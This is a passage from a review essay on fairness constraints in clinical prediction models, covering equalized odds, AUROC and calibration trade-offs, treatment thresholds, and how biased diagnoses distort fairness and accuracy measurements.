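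The rule for choosing among the trained models may have mattered more. For each intervention, Kashyap and colleagues kept the model with the best trade-off between cross-entropy and the average causal effect on validation data. They do not give the formula, but suppose they added the two numbers. On schizophrenia, the baseline's three effects have an average size of 0.068, while a constant prediction has no effect. A model with the baseline's AUROC would have a log loss only about 0.03 lower than the constant's, if its scores are roughly normally distributed within each outcome group. The constant would therefore have the lower total and be chosen over the model.

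This rule also selected equalized-odds models by their causal effects, not by their gaps in true and false positive rates. It could therefore have selected a weight that made patients' scores nearly identical over one that nearly equalized the error rates and kept most of the accuracy.

The tables do not report error-rate gaps for the baseline model or for the equalized-odds models after training, so they don't show whether the latter satisfied equalized odds. Training with a penalty calculated from predicted probabilities doesn't guarantee equalized odds because, as *fairret* (2023) notes, such a penalty only approximates a criterion defined for yes-or-no decisions. Shrinking the scores toward the base rate reduces the penalty, but a threshold that moves with the scores still flags the same patients, so the error-rate gaps don't change.

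Kashyap and colleagues also do not report results for each penalty weight, which would show whether accuracy fell gradually or all at once. They did not adjust the baseline model's thresholds by group, the simplest way to impose equalized odds.

### Causal penalties sometimes failed too

Path-specific in-processing used the same range of weights and the same selection rule, and some of its models also fell close to chance. On diabetes, penalizing only the spurious effect reduced the AUROC from 0.723 to 0.518. The baseline model's spurious effect was only 0.003, with an interval that included zero, so the penalty should have barely lowered the AUROC.

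Penalizing all three effects on the same task gave an AUROC of 0.689. That model's spurious effect was nearly zero (0.002), so it also met the weaker requirement of having no spurious effect. A model that has to meet only the weaker requirement can therefore reach roughly 0.689, so the further drop to 0.518 must come from the algorithm or the tuning.

The same happened for lupus, where penalizing only the direct effect gave 0.511 and penalizing all three effects gave 0.654. The estimated direct effect was −0.002 in both models. These results make it hard to attribute the chance-level predictions to the difference between causal and non-causal criteria.

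### Whether systemic disparities explain the loss

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that equalized odds and fair representations cannot maintain reasonable performance when they target systemic disparities in healthcare. The best argument for this view is that these methods suppress signals related to the group regardless of why the relation exists. Kashyap and colleagues note that most clinical variables could be effects of the sensitive attribute. If living conditions make diabetes more common among Black patients, then much of what predicts diabetes in the record also predicts race, and a representation that hides race would have to discard it.

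Equalized odds is more permissive because it allows predictions to differ between groups when the outcome does. But it still restricts the use of signals that differ between groups among patients with the same outcome. For example, a model that relies on the heart attack symptoms typical of men will detect a larger share of heart attacks in men than in women. With one threshold for all patients, the model can equalize the rates only by relying less on some of its best evidence or by finding other evidence that works better for women.

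*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) explains that a causal method constrains only the chosen paths. The method can therefore leave some of this evidence intact if the developer decides that the path through the clinical record reflects real illness.

The heart attack results give this argument some support. Causally fair resampling removed the direct effect and kept an AUROC of 0.809, but left an indirect effect of 0.107. Two feature-selection methods, which only drop input variables, reduced the indirect effect further, to 0.074 and 0.027, but their AUROCs fell to 0.757 and 0.695. Removing group differences that act through the patient record seems to reduce accuracy.

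But this loss of accuracy is gradual, and it does not explain a constant score. The path-specific models that penalized all three effects still reached AUROCs of 0.654, 0.689 and 0.739. "Unbiased" feature selection is even stronger evidence against this explanation. It drops the variables that differ most between the groups, regardless of the causal path, yet its AUROC was between 0.641 and 0.698 on all four diseases. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that it worked because the variables in a health record overlap, so a model can still learn about a patient's health after losing the most biased ones. If so, a fair representation should also have been able to hide much of the group information while keeping useful information about the disease.

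### What a fair rerun would include

For a fair rerun, the researchers would start every method from the same well-trained baseline and plot AUROC against the remaining gap in error rates. This would avoid the problems that Cruz and Hardt found in earlier comparisons. For lupus and diabetes, the researchers would first have to find out why the baseline predictions are so high.

The easiest addition would be threshold adjustment, since Kashyap and colleagues already have all the data it needs. The ROC curves for each group would also give the highest AUROC that any adjustment of those scores can reach under equalized odds, which would put an upper limit on how much AUROC must be lost to meet the criterion. Cruz and Hardt chose thresholds on validation data and measured the results on separate test data, and the same split would work here.

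For penalty training, the weights should range from zero through very small values, with results reported for each. A weight of zero should reproduce the baseline, and if it doesn't, the fault is in the code or the training procedure. For fair representations, the equivalent check sets the parity weight to zero and varies the number of prototypes, which distinguishes accuracy lost to compression from accuracy lost to the fairness constraint.

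The researchers should select each model by its own criterion, for example the highest validation AUROC among models whose error rates differ between groups by no more than 0.05. They should also repeat the training from several random starts and report the spread of scores and the AUROC in each group. These steps would make a constant model obvious and reveal a reversed ranking in the validation data before anyone reported it as accuracy lost to fairness. The lupus results would still be difficult to interpret, because their intervals extend about 0.06 on either side of each AUROC and only more cases can narrow them.

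## What equalized odds has cost in other clinical studies

In other clinical studies, equalized odds has usually lowered AUROC far less than it did in the four-disease comparison. However, many of these studies closed only part of the gap in error rates, which may be why AUROC fell less.

### Losses within every group

Pfohl and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They combined databases, outcomes and sensitive attributes in 25 ways.

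| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Sensitive attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of at least 7 days, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of at least 7 days, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care stay over 3 days, over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

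For each combination, they trained neural networks with six penalties at ten strengths. Two penalties targeted equalized odds, two targeted equal opportunity and two targeted demographic parity.

Pfohl and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, performance fell steadily in every group as they increased the weight on an equalized-odds or equal-opportunity penalty. AUROC fell, log loss rose, and the predicted risks became less well calibrated. The paper shows these changes in plots rather than tables, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

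The only AUROC change they report in numbers is a gain from a demographic parity penalty. At a weight of 3.6, the AUROC for readmission among Black patients at Stanford rose from 0.66 to 0.69. The penalty may have kept the network from fitting noise in a small group. But the data included only 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8 percent were readmitted, and the test set held a tenth of all patients. The gain therefore depends on about 45 readmissions and could easily be due to chance.

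Some of the loss in this study may come from the tuning or the algorithm rather than from equalized odds itself. Pfohl and colleagues chose the network's size and learning rate for the baseline model and kept them for the penalized models, which favors the baseline. They also point out that a penalty may give a worse trade-off than a method that imposes equalized odds directly as a constraint.

### Small losses in COVID-19 screening

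Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) reported much smaller losses in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*. They trained a neural network to detect COVID-19 in patients arriving at English emergency departments, alongside an adversary trained to predict each patient's ethnicity. The training data came from Oxford and included 701 infected patients. The test data covered 72,223 patients at four hospital trusts.

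Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised AUROC by 0.001 in Oxford, left it unchanged in Bedfordshire, and lowered it by 0.003 in Birmingham and 0.010 in Portsmouth. All AUROCs were between 0.85 and 0.90.

The correction was small too. Yang and colleagues measured unfairness as the standard deviation of the true and false positive rates across ethnic groups. The standard deviation of the true positive rate fell from 0.039 to 0.022 in Oxford, but by only 0.001 at the other three trusts. The standard deviation of the false positive rate fell most in Birmingham, from 0.051 to 0.039, and did not fall at all in Portsmouth.

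Some of these figures are mostly noise. The Bedfordshire data included only 36 Black patients. At the average infection rate, about four of them would have been infected, so detecting one more would raise that group's true positive rate by about 25 percentage points.

A small change in AUROC can also come with a larger change in decisions. In Portsmouth, the two models had nearly the same true positive rate, but their false positive rates were 32.8 and 37.3 percent, a difference of about 1,600 false positives among the roughly 35,900 uninfected patients there.

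### Eight methods in two emergency departments

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *FAIM*, used one American dataset and one from Singapore to compare eight models that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to the hospital. Their own method, FAIM, generates hundreds of logistic regression models that predict almost equally well but weight the inputs differently. Some leave out race, sex or both. FAIM ranks the models by fairness, and developers and clinicians choose among them. Because all of these models are nearly as accurate as the best one, the method cannot lose much accuracy, but tests are needed to show how much of the fairness gap between groups it can close.

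In the table, the gap is the largest difference in either true or false positive rate among subgroups defined by both race and sex.

| Method | Gap, US | AUROC, US | Gap, Singapore | AUROC, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.316 | 0.790 | 0.299 | 0.804 |
| Leaving out race and sex | 0.159 | 0.787 | 0.252 | 0.803 |
| FAIM | 0.147 | 0.786 | 0.234 | 0.802 |
| Reweighing the training data | 0.206 | 0.789 | 0.244 | 0.803 |
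| Fair-GLM (changes the training) | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.260 | 0.802 |
| Adversarial training | 0.189 | 0.743 | 0.357 | 0.748 |
| Reductions | 0.037 | 0.706 | 0.036 | 0.664 |
| Threshold adjustment | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.685 | 0.601 |

In the American data, FAIM halved the gap and lowered AUROC by 0.004. Leaving out race and sex narrowed the gap nearly as much without any special method. A gap of 0.147 is still large, because it means one subgroup's true or false positive rate differs from another's by almost 15 percentage points.

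The reductions method, which turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training runs on reweighted data, closed almost 90 percent of the gap in both countries. Its AUROC was lower than the baseline model's by 0.084 in the American data and 0.140 in the Singaporean data, but these figures exaggerate the loss because the method produced only yes-or-no predictions, while the baseline produced risk scores. The AUROC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of its true positive rate and one minus its false positive rate, so, unlike the AUROC of a risk score, it doesn't reflect any ranking of patients on the same side of the threshold.

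Converting the baseline's scores into yes-or-no predictions too makes the comparison fairer. At the thresholds Liu and colleagues chose, the baseline's AUROC falls to 0.720 in the American data and 0.733 in Singapore. Compared with this baseline, the reductions method lowers AUROC by 0.014 in the American data and 0.070 in Singapore. Most of the American loss disappears, but the one in Singapore is still substantial.

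The threshold adjustment result is questionable because the method is meant to equalize error rates, yet the gap more than doubled in both countries. With samples this large, a correctly fitted adjustment should leave only a small gap in new data. The software may have equalized error rates between two broad groups, while the researchers measured the gap across many smaller ones. Whatever the reason, the low AUROCs of 0.594 and 0.601 do not show how much equalized odds reduces AUROC, because these models did not come close to satisfying it.

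### Newer methods

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, designed a penalty that a constant score cannot satisfy. For each batch of training images, the program finds the group whose diseased patients have the lowest average predicted risk, searching across age, race and sex together. It then calculates

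M = log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ) + log Σⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ)

where ℓ is the log odds of the predicted risk, i runs over all patients without the disease, and j runs over the diseased patients in the worst group. The program adds M to the loss whenever M is above zero. A similar term covers the group whose healthy patients have the highest average predicted risk.

A model that gives every patient the same score has M equal to log(n₀ × n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients in the two sums. This is above zero in any batch of ordinary size, so the model is penalized. To lower M, a model has to score the worst group's diseased patients well above patients without the disease. The penalty therefore favors better predictions for the worst group and does not directly require equal error rates.

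Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 retinal maps for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions. For glaucoma, the average gap across age, race and sex fell from 0.354 to 0.226, and AUROC fell by 0.006. For the X-rays, the gap fell from 0.254 to 0.127, and AUROC fell by 0.007. Of the five other fairness methods they tried, adversarial training came closest on the X-rays, with a gap of 0.154 and an AUROC loss of 0.010. On glaucoma, a method that minimizes the information about group membership in the model's internal representation reached a gap of 0.252 but reduced AUROC by 0.061.

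These gaps are on a different scale from those in the emergency departments because Kurian and colleagues compare rates by division:

gap = 1 − ½ (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

Suppose two groups have true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.72 and false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.05. The differences are only 0.08 and 0.05, but this formula gives a gap of 0.30.

*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts risk scores after a model has produced them and lets the developer choose how much to correct. It aims to reduce the gap in cross-group ranking. In autism prediction, for example, this gap would be the difference between how often an autistic girl ranks above a boy without autism and how often an autistic boy ranks above a girl without it. Closing the gap is necessary for equalized odds but not sufficient.

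FairPOT moves a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's highest scores toward the corresponding scores in the other group. In 43,945 clinical records, another method that fully aligned boys' and girls' scores left a smaller gap than FairPOT but lowered AUROC substantially. For most other levels of correction, FairPOT kept a higher AUROC than the other methods.

Liu, Shen and colleagues also report that FairPOT improved both accuracy and fairness among the patients with the highest scores. But in that experiment they first retrained the model to rank those patients well and then compared the result with the original model, so the retraining could explain much of the gain in accuracy.

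In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used models to predict which outpatients taking medication for opioid addiction would leave treatment early and which would stay more than 180 days. The models overestimated Black patients' risk of leaving early and older patients' chances of staying. Reweighting the data, constraining the training and adjusting the thresholds narrowed some gaps, but often raised the error rates of other groups or lowered overall performance.

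### Cost compared with the size of the correction

The table lists how much of each gap the main methods closed. The gap for COVID-19 is the standard deviation of the true positive rate. The studies measure gaps differently, so only the percentages can be compared, and only roughly.

| Task and method | Gap before | Gap after | Share closed | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Oxford, adversarial training | 0.039 | 0.022 | 42% | +0.001 |
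| COVID-19 in Portsmouth, adversarial training | 0.049 | 0.048 | 2% | −0.010 |
| COVID-19 in Birmingham, adversarial training | 0.099 | 0.098 | 1% | −0.003 |
| Admission in the US, FAIM | 0.316 | 0.147 | 53% | −0.004 |
| Admission in Singapore, FAIM | 0.299 | 0.234 | 22% | −0.002 |
| Glaucoma, worst-group penalty | 0.354 | 0.226 | 36% | −0.006 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-group penalty | 0.254 | 0.127 | 50% | −0.007 |
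| Admission in the US, reductions | 0.316 | 0.037 | 88% | −0.014 (yes-or-no predictions) |
| Admission in Singapore, reductions | 0.299 | 0.036 | 88% | −0.070 (yes-or-no predictions) |

Several methods closed a third to a half of the gap while lowering AUROC by less than 0.01. Closing nearly all of the gap lowered AUROC more, and the size of the drop varied widely between two hospitals with the same task and method. At Portsmouth, a model lost accuracy with almost no gain in fairness.

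Even the working method in the table that lost the most accuracy produced a model that performed well above chance, which suggests that the chance-level results at Columbia are not typical of equalized odds. The comparison is imperfect because a penalty is less likely to favor a constant score when the outcome is common, and most of these outcomes are much more common than a heart attack within a year. For example, about half the retinal maps showed glaucoma.

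### Why unequal base rates conflict with calibration

A model's predicted risks can become wrong even when its AUROC stays the same. If base rates differ between groups, any imperfect model that satisfies equalized odds will get some of these risks wrong.

To see why, take a risk score that satisfies equalized odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient in group g with score s has the outcome are

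odds = p_g / (1 − p_g) × L(s)

Here p_g is the group's base rate, and L(s) is the share of patients with the outcome who have score s, divided by the share of patients without the outcome who have it. Equalized odds makes L(s) the same in every group, so the odds of the outcome at any score differ between groups by the same factor as the base-rate odds.

With base rates of 20 and 10 percent, the factor is 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25. A score that means a 20 percent risk in the group with less disease means a 36 percent risk in the other group. A clinic that reads the score as 20 percent for everyone underestimates the risk in the group with more disease, while reading it as 36 percent overestimates the risk in the group with less. For rare diseases, the ratio of the true risks at a given score is close to the ratio of the base rates.

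The conflict remains even if the developer asks only for correct averages. Let m₁ be the mean score of patients with the outcome and m₀ the mean score of those without it, and suppose both are equal across groups. A group's average predicted risk is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀. This equals its base rate p only if

p (1 − m₁) = (1 − p) m₀

As p rises, the left side can only rise or stay at zero, and the right side can only fall or stay at zero. The equation can therefore hold for two different base rates only if both sides are zero. That requires m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

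Recalibrating the score separately for each group would change the groups' scores by different amounts, so a common threshold would no longer give them equal error rates.

In the autism data, 3.1 percent of boys and 1.0 percent of girls had a diagnosis. If the original scores were well calibrated, moving all the girls' scores onto the boys' distribution would raise the girls' average predicted risk to 3.1 percent, about three times their recorded rate. Moving only some of the scores would cause a smaller error.

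In Pfohl and colleagues' study, the baseline models were well calibrated in each group, and equalized-odds penalties generally made calibration worse. In some cases, the penalties also caused outcome rates to differ between groups at the same predicted risk.

### What happens at a treatment threshold

Calibration matters most when doctors treat everyone above a fixed level of risk. Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and does harm H to one who would not. Treating a patient with risk p is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, which means when p is above

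t = H / (H + B)

A threshold of 7.5 percent therefore implies that the benefit is about 12 times the harm. If these values are the same for every patient, fairness seems to require the same threshold for everyone. But a single threshold usually produces unequal error rates.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients whose true risks are known. Each patient's risk is either 5 or 15 percent, and the clinic treats everyone above 7.5 percent.

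| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 15 percent risk, all treated | 500 | 100 |
| Patients at 5 percent risk, none treated | 500 | 900 |
| Expected cases | 100 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 9% |

The clinic treats patients with the same risk alike, but the error rates differ greatly because more of group A is at high risk. To equalize the rates, the clinic would have to treat people in group B whom the treatment would harm more than help, or withhold it from people in group A who would benefit.

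American guidelines for preventing heart attacks and strokes use thresholds of this kind. They recommend considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk is above 7.5 percent, and high-intensity statins above 20 percent. Researchers tested how equalized odds affects these decisions, using data on 25,619 people from six long-running American studies. They compared an ordinary model, the same model recalibrated separately for Black and non-Black women and men, and a model penalized for unequal error rates at the two thresholds.

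The penalty lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.827 for the ordinary model to 0.822. At the 7.5 percent threshold, it reduced the standard deviation of the groups' false positive rates from 0.094 to 0.054. But it also greatly changed the predicted risks.

| Model | Actual risk when the prediction is 7.5% | Actual risk when the prediction is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
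| Equalized-odds penalty | 4.2% | 43.6% |

Under the penalized model, a patient would need an actual risk of about 44 percent (interval 33 to 54 percent) to reach the 20 percent threshold for high-intensity treatment. At the other threshold, doctors would start considering statins for people with an actual risk of only 4 percent.

These errors suggest that the model reduced its penalty by compressing its predictions. People with actual risks between about 4 and 44 percent received predictions between 7.5 and 20 percent, so more people crossed the lower threshold and fewer crossed the upper one. The model had moved partway toward giving everyone the same score. Error rates tend to converge between groups when a model flags nearly everyone or nearly no one. AUROC alone would not have revealed this compression.

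Recalibrating the penalized model once for all patients could correct the average error, since it still ranked them in almost the same order. But the researchers had equalized the error rates at predictions of 7.5 and 20 percent, and after recalibration those thresholds would fall at different points on the original score. The groups would also still differ in calibration. At the 20 percent threshold, the standard deviation of the groups' calibration errors was 0.039 for the penalized model and 0.016 for the ordinary one.

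Recalibration by group also has drawbacks. At the 7.5 percent threshold, it made the share of missed cases vary more between groups, raising the standard deviation from 0.020 to 0.038. At 20 percent, it corrected the overall average but changed the error for Black men from an overestimate of 3.3 points to an underestimate of 7.1 points. The researchers had about 2,560 people for recalibration, few of them at high risk, so this result may be partly noise.

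### The levelling-down objection

Critics object that a developer can often reach equality only by making predictions worse for the better-served group, as in the two-group example of threshold adjustment. The results in Pfohl and colleagues' study of clinical data were in some ways worse, because the penalties usually reduced performance for every group, including those that the baseline model already served badly. Even someone willing to accept worse predictions for the better-served group in exchange for greater equality has no reason to want this result if a more accurate alternative is available.

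The reductions method in Singapore is a clear case of levelling down, and Liu, Ning and colleagues describe the result as "impartially poor performance." The baseline model flagged 71.3 percent of the patients who were later admitted, so the true positive rate in its best-served subgroup was at least 71.3 percent. Under the reductions method, the overall rate was 54.2 percent and the subgroup rates were within 3.5 points of one another. No subgroup can then have had a rate above 57.7 percent, so the one the baseline served best lost at least 13.6 points. The rate in the worst-served subgroup may have risen or fallen.

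Some of that drop reflects a stricter threshold, since the false positive rate also fell, from 24.7 to 21.5 percent. But that improvement is much smaller than the loss in true positives.

Developers usually need better information about the worse-served group to raise its accuracy instead. For example, Zink and colleagues added self-reported conditions to the diabetes model, which improved detection among people who had trouble paying for care. Kurian and colleagues used a training penalty with the same aim, but their gap measure does not show whether error rates improved for the worst-served group.

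### The case for comparing error rates

Defenders of equal error rates can answer that errors determine who gets help. Wang and colleagues argue that in opioid treatment, a missed patient loses the chance of early support, and a false alarm leads to unnecessary monitoring. If the model misses more patients in one group, that group gets less help for the same need.

This argument is stronger when treatment is scarce. Many opioid programs cannot offer counseling and close follow-up to everyone. If a program has a fixed number of places, flagging fewer patients in the better-served group can free places for the other group. The same reasoning does not apply to statins, because they are not scarce and withholding them from a man at high risk does not help a woman at high risk.

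Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better data on the worse-served group, because they cannot benefit from accurate predictions for one group while predicting badly for another. This argument works well for a bank, which loses money when its predictions are poor. In a hospital, much of the harm from poor predictions falls on patients whose disease the model misses while the developers are still improving it.

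The best reply is that a model can be calibrated for a group and still serve it very badly. Suppose a developer has no useful data on group B in the treatment example and gives everyone in it the group's average risk of 6 percent. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but nobody in B crosses the 7.5 percent threshold, so the 100 people at 15 percent risk go untreated. The true positive rate falls from 25 percent to zero. Comparing error rates would reveal this problem, which a calibration check would miss.

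Error rates can differ between groups because their risks are distributed differently, because the model has worse information about one group, or both. Only the worse information is a fault in the model. Calibration also depends on the recorded outcomes, which may be biased.

This supports measuring error rates without always forcing them to be equal. The ethics framework *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* takes a similar position. It defines fairness partly as similar performance for different types of patients, and asks developers to consider any difference, even one that favors a disadvantaged group, but it does not give every difference the same ethical weight. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using fairness measures to monitor a clinical model only when developers can relate those measures to the effects of the treatment that the model triggers. If developers cannot do this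 responsibly, it may be right not to use a model.

Anderson and colleagues tried to connect predictions to patients' outcomes for UTICalc, the calculator for urinary tract infections in young children. Its revised version did better on equal opportunity, but they argue that equality in predictions is an incomplete test when outcomes matter at least as much. They built a decision tree that covers the steps from prediction through testing and treatment and assigns a value to each outcome. Developers can use such a tree to compare how a missed infection or an unnecessary catheter affects children in each group, instead of assuming that equal error rates benefit each group equally.

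## Accuracy measured against biased diagnoses

In the clinical studies described so far, researchers measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, so a model could score well by repeating doctors' mistakes. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women than in men, a fairness method could help a model detect more of the missed cases and still appear to reduce its accuracy.

### Three clinical examples of label bias

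Labels are the recorded outcomes that a model learns from. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and the outcome of interest that differs between groups. It can arise when doctors record the outcome inaccurately, for example by missing a heart attack, or when developers choose the wrong outcome to predict, such as the cost of care instead of illness.

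In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 patients who came to an Edinburgh hospital with a suspected heart attack. Doctors there used a standard blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with one threshold for both sexes. The researchers also ran a more sensitive test with a lower threshold for women, because women's upper limit of normal is about half of men's. In *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison in 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. The counts below leave out heart damage from other causes, such as anemia.

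| Patients | Heart attacks by standard test | Heart attacks by sensitive test | Share the standard test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Edinburgh | 55 | 111 | 50% |
| Men, Edinburgh | 117 | 131 | 11% |
| Women, ten hospitals | 1,609 | 2,010 | 20% |
| Men, ten hospitals | 2,904 | 3,018 | 4% |

In Edinburgh, 25 percent of the women whose heart attacks the standard test missed died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24 percent of the women whose heart attacks it identified and 4 percent of the women without one. But the size of the bias depends on how a heart attack is defined. With a single threshold for both sexes, the sensitive test would have identified heart attacks in 80 women and 142 men in Edinburgh. In the larger study, women's outcomes did not improve after doctors began using the sensitive test, perhaps because women still received about half as many treatments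 as men.

Schizophrenia may be overdiagnosed in Black patients. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* found that in American outpatient visits from 2010 to 2015, Black patients had nearly twice the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis that white patients had. *The weaponization of medicine* cites a meta-analysis that puts the ratio at about 2.4. Kashyap and colleagues attribute the overdiagnosis to differences in how clinicians interpret mood symptoms.

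These ratios don't show how much of the difference is misdiagnosis, since trauma and discrimination could also make the illness more common. In the meta-analysis, structured interviews and symptom checklists did not significantly reduce the difference, so either some of it is real or these tools have the same bias as ordinary diagnosis.

The schizophrenia labels in the four-disease comparison contain many errors. Kashyap and colleagues cite a validation study in which only 77 percent of the patients who met their definition of schizophrenia actually had it. They do not report this figure separately for Black and white patients.

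The best-known example of predicting the wrong thing is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs. It predicted future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this made Black patients less likely to enter the programs than white patients with the same need. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes this as label choice bias.

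*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) explains that a patient's health care costs can differ from their need for care because of economic circumstances, poor insurance or undertreatment. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other $6,000 because she cannot get appointments. A model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient higher. Equalized odds would not correct this if the developer also used cost to define true positives.

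*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained two models of future cost on patient data from the same case. The complex model used demographics, current health and past costs, while the simple one used only current health. The researchers tested how well each predicted which patients would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. They concluded that leaving out predictors can make such a tool both more accurate and fairer. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect access to care, which is not what the program needs to measure. The AUROCs in the four-disease comparison may likewise overstate how much real accuracy the feature-selection methods lost.

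### How missed diagnoses distort error rates

Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 70 of them. A model flags 120 women, 80 of whom have the disease. Its true positive rate is 80 percent, and its false positive rate is 40 out of 900, or 4.4 percent.

A researcher with only the recorded diagnoses would calculate a different false positive rate. If doctors missed patients at random, the model flags 80 percent of the diagnosed women (56 of 70) and 80 percent of the women whose disease was missed (24 of 30). The recorded true positive rate is still 80 percent, but the 24 flagged women without a diagnosis count as false positives, which raises the recorded false positive rate to 64 out of 930, or 6.9 percent.

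Suppose also that doctors have diagnosed every ill man, and that the model's actual true and false positive rates for men are also 80 and 4.4 percent. The model serves both sexes equally well, yet a test of equalized odds shows a gap of 2.4 percentage points in false positive rates. A developer could close the gap by flagging about 22 more healthy men per 1,000 men, which would help nobody, or by flagging fewer women. If the developer removed women's flags at random until their recorded false positive rate fell to 4.4 percent, about 35 percent of the flags would go, and 28 ill women would lose theirs. The true positive rate for women would fall to 52 percent, and equalized odds would then require the same rate for men.

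This distortion is much smaller for rare diseases. If only 10 of the 1,000 women were ill and doctors had diagnosed 7 of them, a model with the same true rates would have a recorded false positive rate of 4.7 percent, compared with a true rate of 4.4 percent.

In Edinburgh, however, the missed diagnoses were systematic. The women who were missed had troponin levels below the standard test's threshold, so a model trained on the old diagnoses would learn to treat similar patients as healthy. Suppose the model flags 56 of the 70 diagnosed women but only 6 of the 30 undiagnosed ones, along with the same 40 healthy women.

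| | True TPR | Recorded TPR | True FPR | Recorded FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 80% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Women, random omissions | 80% | 80% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Women, model repeats the omissions | 62% | 80% | 4.4% | 4.9% |

In the last case, a test of equalized odds would show almost no gap, even though the model detects 80 percent of the ill men and only 62 percent of the ill women. The test can therefore show a disparity that doesn't exist or miss one that does, depending on which ill women the doctors failed to diagnose.

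Overdiagnosis distorts the true positive rate. Suppose 100 Black patients have a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia but only 75 have the illness. A model that flags 80 percent of ill patients and 4 percent of healthy ones would flag 61 of the 100, for a recorded true positive rate of 61 percent. The rate would be 80 percent for white patients whose diagnoses were all correct. A developer who tried to equalize these rates would have to flag more Black patients, repeating the overdiagnosis.

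### How label errors change AUROC

Label errors also affect AUROC. Let a be the share of recorded cases who are not ill, and b the share of patients without a diagnosis who are ill. If the errors are unrelated to the model's score among patients with the same true status, then

recorded AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½)

For the women in the example with random omissions, a is zero and b is 30/930, or 0.032, so a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.79. The schizophrenia labels have a larger effect. If a is 0.23 and b is close to zero, even a model that identified the illness perfectly would score only 0.885.

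Random errors in the diagnoses pull every model's AUC toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so they don't change which model ranks patients best. They can't make a good model appear no better than chance unless the diagnoses contain almost no information about who has the disease. The fair representations for lupus and diabetes probably gave every patient the same score, so more accurate diagnoses would not improve their AUC.

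Diagnostic errors that differ between groups can change how models rank on measured accuracy. Suppose 10 percent of both men and women are ill, but doctors have diagnosed 10 percent of the men and 7 percent of the women. A model that uses only sex, ranking every man above every woman, has a true AUROC of 0.5 but scores about 0.55 when measured against the recorded diagnoses. A fairness method that removed the effect of sex would appear to lose 0.05 without losing any real accuracy. Label bias of this size could explain some of the smaller losses in the four-disease comparison, but not losses of 0.2 or 0.3.

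### When a fairness constraint corrects biased data

A fairness constraint can sometimes make a model more accurate at predicting patients' true outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied a disadvantaged group whose true cases are partly missing from the training data or wrongly recorded as healthy. They asked whether, among classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint on the biased data, the one with the fewest errors on that data is also the best at predicting the true outcomes.

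| Method | Some cases absent from the data | Some cases recorded as healthy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers the best classifier | Recovers it | Recovers it |
| Equalized odds | Recovers it | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting the group's cases | Recovers it | Recovers it | Can fail |

The worked example shows why equalized odds fails when doctors miss diagnoses. If they miss them at random, the best classifier's true positive rate, measured against the recorded diagnoses, stays at 80 percent, so the classifier still satisfies equal opportunity. But its recorded false positive rate rises, so it no longer satisfies equalized odds.

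Equal opportunity also prevents a specific mistake. If doctors have missed enough cases in the disadvantaged group, an unconstrained model makes the fewest recorded errors by flagging nobody in that group. Under equal opportunity, it would then have to flag nobody in the other group either, which would cause many errors there. When doctors record some cases as healthy but none are absent from the data, this works if

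(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of all patients, ν is the share of that group's cases that doctors missed, and η is the share of patients in each group whom even the best classifier gets wrong. If half the patients are women and doctors miss half of women's cases, the condition holds for any η below one third.

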